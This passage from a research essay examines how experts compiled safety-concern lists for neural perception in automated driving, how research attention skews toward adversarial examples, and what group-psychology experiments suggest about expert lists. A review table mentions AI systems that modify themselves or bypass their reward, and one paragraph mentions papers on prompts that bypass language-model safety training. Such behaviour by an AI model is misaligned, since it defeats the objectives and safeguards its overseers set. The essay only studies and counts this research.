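The concerns then determined what people worked on. For brittleness, the project required a network to perform well under reasonable disturbances, which the engineers derived from the operational design domain, the data and the sensor specifications. They measured this by the network's performance on corrupted images. One method mixed altered images into the training data, and the engineers tested the resulting network on 14 kinds of corruption absent from that data.

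Another method, aimed at adversarial examples, converts each image into its frequency components, where attacks leave visible traces. It then applies a precomputed filter and converts the image back before passing it to the network. In all, the partners developed and evaluated about 80 such methods. A problem that was not on the list would have had no obvious place in this scheme.

*An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, 2021) describes the project's overall approach, in which this kind of evidence supports an assurance case that starts from a risk analysis.

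Sämann and colleagues had called their strategy a first draft on the way to "an industrial consensus", and Hüger also presents industry consensus as the aim. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, the project achieved this consensus. However, the consensus is about a method for arguing that a system is safe, and partners can agree on how to deal with a concern without agreeing that the list of concerns is complete.

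Hüger does not describe a vote or a procedure for recording objections. His slides carry a notice that the opinions are not necessarily those of Volkswagen. The notice is a formality, but agreement among project staff does not necessarily commit their employers.

### How Siemens extended the list

The Siemens group first published a list of 24 "AI hazards", its term for the root causes of AI risks. Schnitzer and colleagues say the list came from a comprehensive analysis of the state of the art, covering several industries and the views of developers, users, standards bodies and civil society, but they do not describe a search procedure. They based this first version on the needs of one application, a network that detects dangerous faults in power grids.

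The list gives sources for all 24 entries, so readers can trace where it came from. Eight entries cite the Bosch list, and seven cite Schwalbe, Sicking and colleagues' *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods whose authors include staff from Fraunhofer IAIS, Bosch and other automotive suppliers. Four entries cite both, so 11 of the 24 rest at least partly on these two works.

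All nine Bosch concerns have at least a rough counterpart among the 24, although Schnitzer and colleagues cite other sources for three of them. Entries without a Bosch counterpart include harm to users' privacy, poor documentation and too little transparency towards users. These go beyond the weaknesses of a perception network, as one would expect from a list for AI systems in general.

One of the group's edits shows how a single source can end up supporting two entries. If x is an input and y is the correct answer, their joint distribution is

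p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Data drift is a change in p(x), such as when new car models appear on the road. Concept drift is a change in p(y | x), such as when the meaning of a road sign changes. The Siemens list has an entry for each, and both entries cite the Bosch paper by Willers and colleagues. But the Bosch entry on distributional shift describes only a change in the input data, so counting citations would overstate the paper's support for concept drift as a concern.

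To show how a team would use the list, the researchers interviewed the power-grid project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totaling four hours. They ruled out discriminatory bias because the network's only inputs are voltage and current measurements. They kept robustness because measurements can be noisy, but set aside deliberate attacks as extremely unlikely, given the effort an attacker would need. The method requires a written justification for every hazard a team includes or excludes, so how a project filters the list is better documented than how experts compiled it.

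A year later, Schnitzer and colleagues returned to the term "safety concern" in their driverless-train method. They write that the 2023 list expanded an initial compilation by Willers and colleagues, a connection the 2023 paper made less clearly. For poor design choices, they suggest that a set number of independent experts review and approve the reasons for those choices. None of the lists in this family documents a comparable review of its own entries.

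### Why agreement between these lists is weak corroboration

Siemens started from the Bosch list, and the Bosch and Sämann teams knew each other's work, so the presence of brittleness on all three lists doesn't show that three teams discovered the problem independently.

| Person | Part in the lists and related work |
|---|---|
| Stephanie Abrecht | Co-wrote both Bosch lists and the 2021 survey, and discussed the Sämann list with its authors |
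| Peter Schlicht | Reviewed the first Bosch list and co-wrote the Sämann list |
| Christian Hellert | Reviewed the first Bosch list and discussed the Sämann list with its authors |
| Sebastian Sudholt | Co-wrote the first Bosch list and discussed the Sämann list with its authors |
| Matthias Woehrle | Reviewed the first Bosch list and co-wrote the 2021 survey and the revised Bosch list |
| Fabian Hüger | Co-wrote the Sämann list and presented the consortium's concerns in 2021 |

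This is acceptable, since few people know both neural networks and vehicle safety well, and the consortium was trying to produce a shared approach. But when people work together to reach agreement, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than if they had reached it independently.

Suppose, as a toy example, that a team lists a problem with probability 0.8 if the problem matters for safety and 0.4 if it does not. If the odds that the problem matters start out even, one list that includes it raises them to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67 percent. A second, independent list that includes it doubles the odds again, to 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

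Now suppose that the second team simply follows the first list with probability c = 0.8 and otherwise makes up its own mind. Its agreement then multiplies the odds by only

[c + (1 − c) × 0.8] / [c + (1 − c) × 0.4] = 0.96 / 0.88 ≈ 1.09

and the probability rises from 67 to 69 percent. The numbers are invented, but the effect does not depend on them. The more a team relies on an earlier list, the less its agreement adds.

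Disagreement, on the other hand, is as informative as it would be from an independent team, because in this model a team that leaves out a problem on the earlier list must have judged for itself. But if the team only moved the problem under another heading, as happened with efficiency, the omission is little evidence about whether the problem matters. This is one reason it would be useful to know which candidates a team rejected and why.

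Gaps also carry over from one list to the next. If the 2020 Bosch list omits a problem, a team that starts from that list has to think of the problem unprompted. A problem's absence from all of these related lists is therefore weak evidence that it is unimportant.

The same reasoning applies to citations within a single list. Schnitzer and colleagues, for example, cite four sources for lack of robustness, including the Bosch list and the 2021 survey. Abrecht co-wrote both of these, so they should not count as two independent sources.

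### From company lists to standards

Both 2020 lists came with a call for standards. Sämann and colleagues complained that the early version of the SOTIF standard covered machine learning only in very general terms, and only for cars in which a human driver remains the fallback. Willers and colleagues wanted standards bodies to help decide when a concern has been sufficiently addressed, because engineers often cannot calculate the right threshold. They also thought future standards might define which kinds of attack a carmaker must consider.

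Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the consortium's results would feed into the work of ASAM, an industry standards body, and into ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI and safety in road vehicles. Abrecht and colleagues claimed in 2024 that the idea of safety concerns had already inspired ISO/PAS 8800, which they described as upcoming. If a standard with this history contains the same concerns as the Bosch list, part of the overlap exists because the standard drew on this earlier work.

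A committee can still provide a real check. Its agreement is worth most if members from outside the original project name problems before they see the existing list, and if the committee records objections and how it resolved them. Calling a document a consensus guarantees neither. Everyone may support it because nobody disagreed, because the dissenters gave in, or because the wording became vague enough to suit them all, and a safety engineer would want to know which.

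Standards documents can also fill gaps in company lists. Nine of the 24 Siemens entries cite technical documents from ISO and its sister organisation IEC. Five of the nine also cite the Bosch list or the 2021 survey. The other four are:

- an inappropriate degree of automation
- missing requirements for the hardware
- untrustworthy sources of data
- poor understanding of the data

The hardware entry covers the computing power a system needs, so it brings back much of what Abrecht and colleagues had moved under evaluation. It cites an ISO/IEC report on functional safety and AI and a paper on sources of risk. The entry is more useful than another one on brittleness would have been, because it comes from outside the Bosch list and the 2021 survey and adds something the fourteen headings lack.

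Lists like these could become more influential. According to the train paper, a European standards committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, was developing checklists for AI risk management in 2024. If many companies work from the same checklist, they will all miss the concerns it leaves out.

### The case for informal drafting

A few knowledgeable people can write a list quickly. The Bosch authors finished theirs less than seven months after the consortium began, leaving the partners more than two years to use it. A formal procedure would have shortened that time, and an incomplete list early in the project was more useful than a better one at the end. The partners could also revise a draft as they learned more, and Sämann and colleagues presented their list as something to build on.

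Engineers also know things that papers rarely report. The Bosch entry on separating test and training data explains that vehicles record long sequences of nearly identical images and often drive through the same places several times. If some of these images end up in the training data and others in the test data, the network looks better than it is. Developers make this worse by training until the network reaches its target on the test set, which partly fits the network to that set. Because labelled data are expensive, they are also strongly tempted to reuse the test set.

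Willers and colleagues at Bosch cite no paper for this entry, though relevant research already existed. The 2024 version of the entry cites a 2019 study of how well image classifiers perform on newly collected test data. Willers and colleagues do not seem to have needed the literature to recognise the problem.

These lists differ from the literature surveys in ways that bear on the attention-bias hypothesis. The first Bosch list has separate entries for labelling quality, the separation of test data, and metrics that ignore safety. Neither the survey by Adler and colleagues nor the one by Borg and colleagues has a heading for any of these. Adversarial attacks, by contrast, have their own heading in both surveys but come under brittleness or robustness in the Bosch, Sämann and Siemens lists. The Siemens list has a separate entry for data poisoning, a different kind of attack in which the attacker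 tampers with the training data.

That is roughly what the hypothesis predicts, if experts correct for the attention that researchers give to well-benchmarked problems. There are two reasons for caution. The Bosch paper covers only perception in vehicles, so it could be more specific than surveys that also covered aircraft control and medicine. The expert lists are also so closely related that their shared treatment of attacks is closer to one observation than to three.

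Experts who merged entries still addressed attacks. Willers and colleagues propose ten approaches to reducing the risks from their nine concerns, and one deals only with adversarial examples. The consortium's frequency filter also addressed them. Attention bias could therefore affect how much work goes into each part of an entry, even when the headings look balanced.

The main weakness of informal drafting is that the result depends heavily on who takes part. Sämann and colleagues claimed that their five categories covered the weaknesses of neural networks comprehensively, but they supported this only by describing the categories and did not test it. The Bosch revision is more explicit about its limits. It covers perception networks that learn from labelled data or similar training signals, and leaves out recurrent networks and networks with feedback loops. Abrecht and colleagues add that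 end-to-end systems, which learn to drive directly from sensor data, raise problems that their fourteen concerns do not cover.

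## How research attention is distributed, and the case of adversarial examples

The attention-bias hypothesis assumes that researchers write far more about adversarial examples than about problems such as labelling errors or poorly separated test data. Paper counts only partly support this. The literature on adversarial examples is very large, but much of it has little to do with vehicles, and adversarial attacks do not rank first in reviews restricted to safety or testing.

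### How many papers there are on attacks

Carlini (2018), who studies the security of machine learning, recommends a few papers to newcomers and links to an unfiltered list of all papers on adversarial examples. In November 2019, he said the list had more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, a notice about a continuation of the list. The list grew by roughly 180 papers a month between those dates. Waseda's continuation added 2,806 more between mid-September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about 240 a month.

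The two rates are not strictly comparable, because a classifier now selects the papers. It was trained on Carlini's entries and separates listed from unlisted papers very well in tests, but it includes any paper it rates at least 40 percent likely to belong. The entries for August 2026 include work on malware detectors, financial fraud and prompts that bypass a language model's safety training. Of the 40 papers the classifier rated at 90 percent or more that month, only two mention autonomous driving or vehicles in their titles. The Waseda group keeps a separate list for attacks on cars, drones and robots.

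A safety engineer who hears that there are more than 16,000 papers on adversarial examples should therefore discount the figure heavily. Showing that research attention is unbalanced also requires counts for several problems from the same search.

### Counts that compare several problems

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) covers 144 papers on finding faults in learned systems. Keyword searches found 50 of them, and reference lists led to another 59. The team then wrote to those papers' authors, whose replies added the other 35. Willers and colleagues at Bosch cite this survey in their advice on testing, so at least one of the expert lists drew on it.

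The survey sorted the papers by the property they test. Correctness accounts for 38.7 percent, robustness and security together for 26.8 percent, and fairness for 12 percent. Interpretability, efficiency, privacy and how well a model suits its data have fewer than six papers each. The team searched for all of these properties by name, so the search terms probably don't explain the low counts. The figures date from mid-2019, and deliberate attacks are only part of the robustness share.

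Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) cover safety more broadly in a later review, *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and followed references from 11 influential papers. They reduced 2,783 results to 383 papers, added their own keywords after reading the full texts, and grouped the papers into eight types of risk.

| Rank by number of papers | Type of risk | What the papers deal with |
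|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise and outliers | Noisy labels, corrupted inputs, brittle representations |
| 2 | Lack of monitoring | Opaque models, privacy violations |
| 3 | System misspecification | Wrong requirements, poor modelling choices |
| 4 | Lack of control enforcement | Goals that differ from what people want |
| 5 | Unsafe exploration | Agents that break constraints while they learn |
| 6 | Adversarial attacks | Altered inputs, poisoned training data, backdoors |
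| 7 | Non-stationary distributions | Changing conditions, unfamiliar inputs |
| 8 | Undesirable behaviour | Systems that modify themselves or bypass their reward |

Adversarial attacks rank sixth in research attention, just ahead of distribution shift. Noisy labels belong to the largest group, which weakens the case for using labelling as the standard example of a neglected problem. However, training a network despite wrong labels is a different problem from writing a good labelling guideline, and a safety engineer needs to solve both.

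The ranking also depends on how the groups are defined. The Bosch entry on brittleness would fall in both the first and sixth groups. The search probably favoured the top group because it accepted any machine-learning paper whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and statisticians have long called a method robust when outliers have little effect on it. During screening, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh removed papers that gave no clear safety motivation and papers tied to one narrow application. Those rules would exclude many routine attack papers and some work on driving.

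Other measurements in the same review make attacks look more important. "Adversarial" and "attack" stand out among the terms in the abstracts, and attacks and defences form one of only four clusters in a graph of words that occur together. Such measures favour topics with a fixed vocabulary. Nearly everyone who works on adversarial examples uses the word "adversarial", whereas a paper on labelling might refer to annotation, ground truth or noisy supervision. A team that searches by keyword, or groups abstracts by shared words, will find a topic with a fixed vocabulary more easily than one with varied terms, even if both have the same number of papers.

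People can also give a topic more prominence in their recommendations than its paper count would suggest. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), an article about the review's results, the first safeguard that Kasirzadeh wants lawmakers to require for safety-critical systems is adversarial-robustness testing. The topic ranks sixth by number of papers, so the recommendation does not follow from the ranking, though it may well be good policy.

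For questions about perception in vehicles, the collection of 383 papers is probably a better guide than the larger one built from it. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) extended the 383 papers to 1,780, with a cut-off in July 2025, so new papers make up 78 percent of the total. They took the new papers from the websites of selected laboratories and individual researchers, because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. The organisations they name include Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND but no car maker or supplier, and they acknowledge that their choice of sources may have introduced selection bias. In the larger collection, safety research mostly anticipates risks from the growing capabilities of AI.

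### Where the safety papers are missing

Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, avoided database searches because they doubted they could list every keyword for machine learning. They went through the 2015 to 2020 output of selected journals and conferences by hand and found 140 papers. Of these, 38 use machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems, 36 examine the safety of systems that contain it, and 74 use it as a tool for safety analysis, with a few papers counted twice.

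The similar figures of 38 and 36 surprised the team, who had expected far more work on using machine learning than on making it safe. They suspected that engineers who put a network in a car often don't use the word "safety", so they searched two vehicle conferences for machine-learning terms alone. They found no papers on the safety of learned components in six years of the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, and a couple at the other conference.

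These counts show how strongly the word "safety" affects the results. The six machine-learning venues yielded only 19 papers on the safety of systems with learned components, while Carlini's list had passed 1,000 papers by late 2019. Much of the research on attacks evidently appears without the search terms used in safety surveys. The counts do not compare adversarial examples with other problems, and the venues exclude the major computer-vision conferences, where much of the work on perception appears.

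A filter of this kind can hide an imbalance or reduce it. Let N be the number of papers on a problem and s the share of them that get past the safety filter. Then

papers found on attacks / papers found on labelling = (N_attacks / N_labelling) × (s_attacks / s_labelling)

Imagine there are fifty times as many papers on attacks as on labelling, but an attack paper is only a tenth as likely to mention safety. A survey limited to papers that mention safety would then include five times as many papers on attacks as on labelling. These numbers are invented, but this effect may help explain why Adler and colleagues found so few methods against attacks when the wider literature was already large. Experts who write a list from memory don't filter papers this way, and may have read much of the wider literature.

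### Why a benchmark draws papers

A team that studies small pixel changes needs very little to get started. It takes an existing set of labelled images and alters each one. Because the changes are too small to affect the meaning, the old labels still give the right answers, and the score follows directly:

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here f is the network, n is the number of test images, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody can try every x′, so a team usually runs the strongest attack it knows and reports the share of images that the network still gets right. That figure is only an upper limit on the true share, and another team can publish a better attack that lowers it.

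Other concerns are harder to turn into a score. Measuring the effect of labelling errors requires a second, better set of labels. Studying how roads change over time requires recordings made years apart. A company's labelling guideline is often specific to one product, so others have difficulty comparing results based on it with their own.

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues list 15 datasets that researchers had used by 2019 to test image classifiers and driving systems. Eleven of them, ranging from handwritten digits to street scenes, were used for robustness tests. Most papers with an experiment used only one or two datasets, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to the cost of training.

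Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied dataset use across machine learning and found that research communities were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. This supports the idea that benchmarks attract work. But the study covers only tasks that already have datasets, so it can't show how many fewer papers are written about a problem because it has no dataset.

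A comparison in the testing survey addresses that question more directly. Of its 144 papers, 119 test supervised learning, in which the training data are labelled with the right answers. Only one tests reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A Google Scholar search returned 2.56 million hits for "reinforcement learning" and 1.61 million for "supervised learning", so overall popularity cannot explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels make it easier to judge whether a test works, and that researchers naturally started with the most widely applied techniques. The first explanation is close to the one in the hypothesis.

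Even so, the gap partly reflects which literature the team searched. Safe reinforcement learning is one of the four clusters in the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who included "reinforcement learning" in their search terms and did not limit their search to testing.

Paper counts cannot detect publication bias in the strict sense. A direct test would need a register of studies created before their results were known, and machine learning has no general register of this kind. Research on adversarial examples may suffer less from this bias than research on other topics, because a failed defence is a success for the attacker and therefore publishable. Willers and colleagues give three examples of broken defences, including one that compresses images before they enter the network, and cite the papers that showed each failure. A researcher who finds that a method for detecting bad labels fails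 on a new dataset has a less compelling result to publish. The literature on attacks may therefore give a fairly accurate account of what does not work, even if it is too large for a safety engineer's purposes.

### What the Bosch citations show

The nine-entry Bosch list of 2020 is a useful test because its makers wrote it as experts but cited research where they had it. One can count the distinct works cited in the description of each concern and compare that count with the number of remedies the paper proposes.

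| Concern | Works cited in its description | Remedies proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Data distribution is not a good approximation of the real world | 0 | 5 |
| Distributional shift over time | 0 | 2 |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | 1 | 5 |
| Unreliable confidence information | 2 | 3 |
| Brittleness | 7 | 5 |
| Inadequate separation of test and training data | 0 | 1 |
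| Dependence on labelling quality | 1 | 1 |
| Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | 0 | 1 |

The descriptions of the nine concerns cite eleven works. Seven of these appear under brittleness, and five of those seven are about adversarial examples. Five of the concerns have no citations.

If published papers had determined which problems got an entry, those five concerns should not be on the list. But the engineers included them, and gave adversarial examples only part of one entry. The number of entries in this list therefore shows no sign of attention bias. The Swedish SMILE review suggests that surveys can turn out differently, since it has a separate heading for adversarial attacks, although that heading was based on very few safety papers.

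The number of remedies doesn't show much bias either. Brittleness has five remedies, but so do the concerns about unrepresentative data and rare situations, which have only one cited work between them. The four concerns with a single remedy are a mixed group. Labelling quality, for example, has one because the obvious response is to write good guidelines and check that people follow them, and a second remedy might add little.

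The imbalance appears in the depth of the advice. Willers and colleagues cite 30 distinct works in their descriptions of ten remedies. Seventeen of these works are cited in the passage on adversarial examples, which is also the longest. Five of the passages cite no research: those on analysing test results, partitioning data, labelling guidelines, safety-aware metrics and continuous updating.

The passage also leans towards pixel-level attacks, which the Bosch team takes less seriously. The team cites only four of the 17 works as examples of physical attacks, such as stickers. Most of the rest cover pixel-level attacks and defences, and a few cover methods that apply to both, such as adversarial training, which the team notes engineers can adapt to stickers or rotations. In the description of brittleness, three of the five works on adversarial examples concern physical attacks, so the team's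 references there are closer to its own view of the risk.

Citations are a rough measure of attention, and the Bosch team may have cited what each topic needed. Defences against attacks are technical and many have failed, so advice on them needs more explanation and more references than advice not to split consecutive video frames between training and test data. The counts don't show whether this or attention bias explains the pattern, and because the same team wrote both the concerns and the remedies, the two count as one piece of evidence. Still, a short passage can leave important work undone. Willers and colleagues ask for metrics that take safety into account, but they name no existing metric that does. Such metrics are hard to design, and a team starting on one in 2020 had little guidance.

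### Whether attacks matter for a car's safety

A long passage on adversarial examples would be justified if they were a serious danger on the road. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubt that most of the research addresses such a danger, because they think papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games not motivated by a specific security concern. These games set a limit, ε, on how much an input can be changed. The limit makes results comparable, but a real attacker has no reason to keep changes too small to see.

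In their stop sign example, someone who wants a car to miss a sign can simply knock it over or cover it. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones even without an attacker. A network that withstands every small pixel change would still miss a fallen sign.

In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make a similar complaint about security research in general. (An attacker can use a gradient to find which small changes to the input will most affect the output.) They argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given defences against adversarial examples low priority. Their evidence comes mainly from areas such as online fraud and phishing, where attackers want money and can easily try again. This evidence does not transfer directly to cars, but it suggests that the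 volume of research is a poor guide to what attackers do.

Physical attacks are more realistic for driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but the success rate across all the systems was much lower than expected from earlier research, which was done mostly on academic models.

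One likely reason is that commercial systems often store a detected sign outside the network, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool the network during nearly the whole approach. A correct detection in a single frame may defeat the attack. A safety concern about the network therefore may not lead to a hazard, and an attack's score on a benchmark of single images can badly overstate the danger. Storing detections could also help an attacker who makes a false sign appear, because the system might retain a single wrong detection.

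A serious reply is that adversarial examples are worth studying even if nobody ever attacks a car, because they measure worst-case behaviour. If a network gives the right answer for every x′ within ε of an image, it also withstands any natural disturbance up to that size. Testing with random noise can't establish this because it samples only a few disturbances.

A toy calculation shows how far apart the two kinds of test can be. Suppose a network's score for "stop sign" is a weighted sum of a million pixel values, and every weight is either +1 or −1. Random noise changes each pixel by +a or −a. Most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically shifts by about

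a × √1,000,000 = 1,000a

Now let someone choose the direction of every change, but make each one a hundred times smaller. Nothing cancels, and the score shifts by

(a/100) × 1,000,000 = 10,000a

The deliberate change is a hundredth of the size and has ten times the effect. Real networks are not simple sums, but the example shows why a network can easily pass a noise test and still fail against an adversary.

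Defenders of the research can take this result as proof that noise tests miss weaknesses. Critics can answer that the million changes all have to be in the right direction, which practically never happens by chance, so the weakness may never matter on a road without attackers. Zhang and colleagues report a milder form of this criticism, that adversarial examples often do not represent real input data.

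The guarantee also covers only small disturbances. Fog or heavy rain changes a large part of the image by far more than a typical ε, so a formally robust network can still fail in bad weather. Zhang and colleagues describe a more realistic testing tool, DeepTest, which applies changes such as blur, fog, rain and different brightness to driving images. It found more than 1,000 cases of wrong behaviour in driving networks, without any attacker. However, some of the images that such tools generate are so unnatural that people can't recognise them either.

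Research on attacks therefore helps with everyday safety when the weak points that a worst-case search finds lie near situations that a car will meet, as with a sticker that resembles ordinary graffiti. It mainly concerns security when the weak points depend on a precise pattern across the whole image.

Which standard applies to a failure depends on whether someone intended to cause it. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which come under a separate standard for road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434. A stop sign that is faded or covered in graffiti can be a triggering condition under ISO 21448. If someone designs a sticker to deceive the camera, the security team handles the case, even though the network may fail for the same reason.

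This division suits the Bosch lists' single entry on brittleness. Engineers can look for the weakness once, but they need to estimate the two risks separately. A team can survey how many signs along a route are damaged and work out how often a car will meet one. The team can't use that survey to estimate how likely an attack is, because an attacker chooses which sign to target, perhaps one at the junction where missing it would do the most harm.

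## Experiments on what groups of experts name, overlook and combine

Experts can make up for researchers' uneven attention only if someone who knows about a neglected problem mentions it and the others agree to keep it. The Bosch lists include no record of the discussions behind them, but psychologists have run many experiments in which they control what each group member knows and count what the group produces. The participants were mostly students and the tasks did not involve neural networks, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong in a workshop than of how often it does.

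### Why people have more ideas alone

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this a year later by giving people 12 minutes to produce ideas, either alone or in groups of four. They pooled the ideas of sets of four people who had worked alone, counting duplicates once. Psychologists call such a set a nominal group because its members never meet. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups.

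*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this kind. The nominal groups did better in 18 of them and tied in the other four, all of which used groups of two. To find out why nominal groups usually did better, Diehl and Stroebe ran four more experiments in Tübingen, Germany, each testing a different explanation or combination of explanations.

The first explanation was free riding, meaning that people make less effort when nobody can tell who contributed what. Forty-eight schoolboys aged 15 to 17 spent 15 minutes suggesting how to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some expected to be assessed individually and others collectively. With individual assessment, four boys working alone produced 84 different ideas between them, while a group of four talking together produced 32. With collective assessment, the figures were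 65 and 24. Free riding reduced the number of ideas, but talking in a group reduced it far more.

The boys who worked alone also had more good ideas, about 13 against 3 under individual assessment. An idea counted as good if it got the top mark for either originality or feasibility and at least the second-best mark for the other. The average quality of the ideas did not differ significantly, so working alone also produced more bad ideas. That is acceptable when listing safety concerns, because a team can discard bad suggestions later but cannot discuss a concern that nobody raised.

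Diehl and Stroebe also tested a second explanation, fear of criticism. In an experiment with 36 psychology students, all working alone, they told some that judges behind a one-way mirror would rate their ideas. On the question of how to improve life in the suburbs, these students averaged 31 ideas, compared with 63 for the others. This failed to replicate an earlier experiment by Maginn and Harris, which had found no effect from a similar set-up. But when Diehl and Stroebe repeated the test with 64 students, some alone and some in groups, fear of criticism did not explain the difference between individuals and groups. They concede that the sample may have been too small.

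The fourth experiment isolated a simpler cause, that only one person in a group can talk at a time. Sixty psychology students suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when another member of their group of four was speaking. In two conditions, they had to wait until all the lights were off to speak.

| Condition | Different ideas from four people (average) |
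|---|---|
| Talking together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, hearing the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, not hearing the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Working alone without lights | 106 |

Having to wait to speak roughly halved the number of ideas, even among people who could not hear the others. Diehl and Stroebe call this production blocking. Each average comes from only three groups, but the difference between the conditions with and without waiting is much larger than the differences within either set. A shortage of time does not explain the drop, because the groups whose members sat in one room talked for only 73 percent of the session.

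It is less clear why waiting reduces the number of ideas so much. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory and stop developing new ones while they wait. They also think that group members may feel less pressure to fill the silence. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx tested whether delays interfere with thinking, using three experiments in which people at computer terminals faced simulated waits. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, a review of three decades of research, also treats blocking as the main cause of the loss.

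Engineers in a workshop have to take turns, as the students did, but unlike the students they have time to prepare, notes, and years of experience that a colleague's remark might bring to mind. The loss in a workshop could therefore be much smaller than half. It should also matter less for a document that a few people write over several months, which is probably closer to how the Bosch lists came about, than for a one-day meeting with fifteen participants. Bouchard and Hare compared groups of five, seven and nine and found that the gap between real and nominal groups grew with group size.

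Inviting experts can make people more reluctant to speak. Diehl and Stroebe describe a 1969 experiment in which Collaros and Anderson told some participants that everyone else in their group had done this kind of work before. Those groups produced the fewest ideas and reported more inhibition than groups that were told nothing about expertise. Participants may have feared looking foolish or assumed that the experts would think of everything. Either reaction could keep a labelling supervisor quiet in a group of machine-learning specialists.

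### What only one person knows

A group can have all the information it needs and still fail to use it. Stasser and Titus (1985) showed this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, in which 228 university students, in groups of four, chose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A's full profile had eight positive, four neutral and four negative points. The full profiles of candidates B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative points.

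Some groups received the full profiles. In others, Stasser and Titus divided the information so that each student saw only two of A's eight positive points but all four negative ones. In one version, every student also saw all of B's positive points but only one of its negative ones. B then looked best to most students, although each group of four together had enough information to work out that A was better. In another version, two members of each group received information that favoured B, and the other two received information that favoured C. Stasser and Titus had warned all the students that their information might be incomplete and that others might know more.

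| Information before the discussion | Students preferring A before | Students preferring A after | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has all of it | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Divided, and most students lean towards B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Divided, and students split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Discussion did not correct the students' first impressions. Support for B rose from 61 to 75 percent where most students leaned towards B. Stasser and Titus had expected groups that disagreed at the start to exchange more information and find the better candidate, but the results did not support this. All seven groups that chose A despite having divided information happened to start with at least two members who preferred A.

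Their explanation is that people are more likely to mention points that several members know and points that support what they already prefer. But they did not record the discussions, so they inferred what had happened from the groups' choices and from what students could remember before and afterwards. In the groups with divided information, students remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, but no more of the bad points that others could have told them about.

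In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) examined what groups of three said while working out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The researchers gave half the information to all three members and divided the rest among them. The groups talked more about the shared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

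More than one experiment supports the finding. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 such studies from 25 years of research. Psychologists call these tasks hidden profiles because a group can identify the best option only by combining its members' information. The meta-analysis examined several measures, including information coverage, which is roughly how much of its members' unique information a group brings up.

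Familiarity between members seems to help when each member knows something the others don't. In Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale's *Group composition and decision making*, groups tried to identify the culprit in a criminal case. When each member had clues that nobody else had, groups in which at least two members knew each other did best. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. The four people who wrote the first Bosch list worked in the same department, which could have made it easier for one of them to raise an unusual problem. It could also mean that they already had much the same experience.

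### Five experts and one labelling fault

In a hypothetical example, five engineers meet to list the safety concerns of a pedestrian detector. All of them have read about adversarial examples, but only one has checked the labels closely and noticed that the labelling guideline excludes anyone more than half hidden by a parked car. A network trained on those labels learns to ignore people who are about to step into the road.

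Suppose each engineer has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any problem he or she knows about, independently of the others. If k engineers know about a problem, the chance that somebody mentions it is

P(mentioned) = 1 − (1 − 0.4)ᵏ

This gives 92 percent for adversarial examples (k = 5) and 40 percent for the labelling fault (k = 1). On average, 2 engineers will mention adversarial examples and 0.4 will mention the labelling fault. This difference arises even if nobody thinks attacks are more dangerous. Inviting five more people who have read about attacks would raise the first figure above 99 percent and leave the second at 40 percent.

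The 40 percent is invented, and the model may give the labelling fault a better chance of getting an entry than a real meeting would. If the chair asks who agrees that a problem deserves an entry, four people can support adversarial examples from their own knowledge, but the engineer who found the labelling fault has to convince the others because nobody else knows about it.

The effect may also be smaller for lists than for choices. The students had to pick one candidate, so each fact about A competed with facts about B. A list can include both adversarial examples and labelling faults, and a single mention may be enough to add either. The preference for shared knowledge should therefore do less damage while people are collecting concerns than later, when they compare them to decide which to merge or drop.

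This mechanism suggests how attention bias could get into an expert list. Most specialists will have come across a problem that has thousands of papers, so it becomes shared knowledge. But a fault in one company's labelling guideline has no papers, and only one person may know about it. Experts could therefore produce a list that favours heavily published problems even if they never search the literature.

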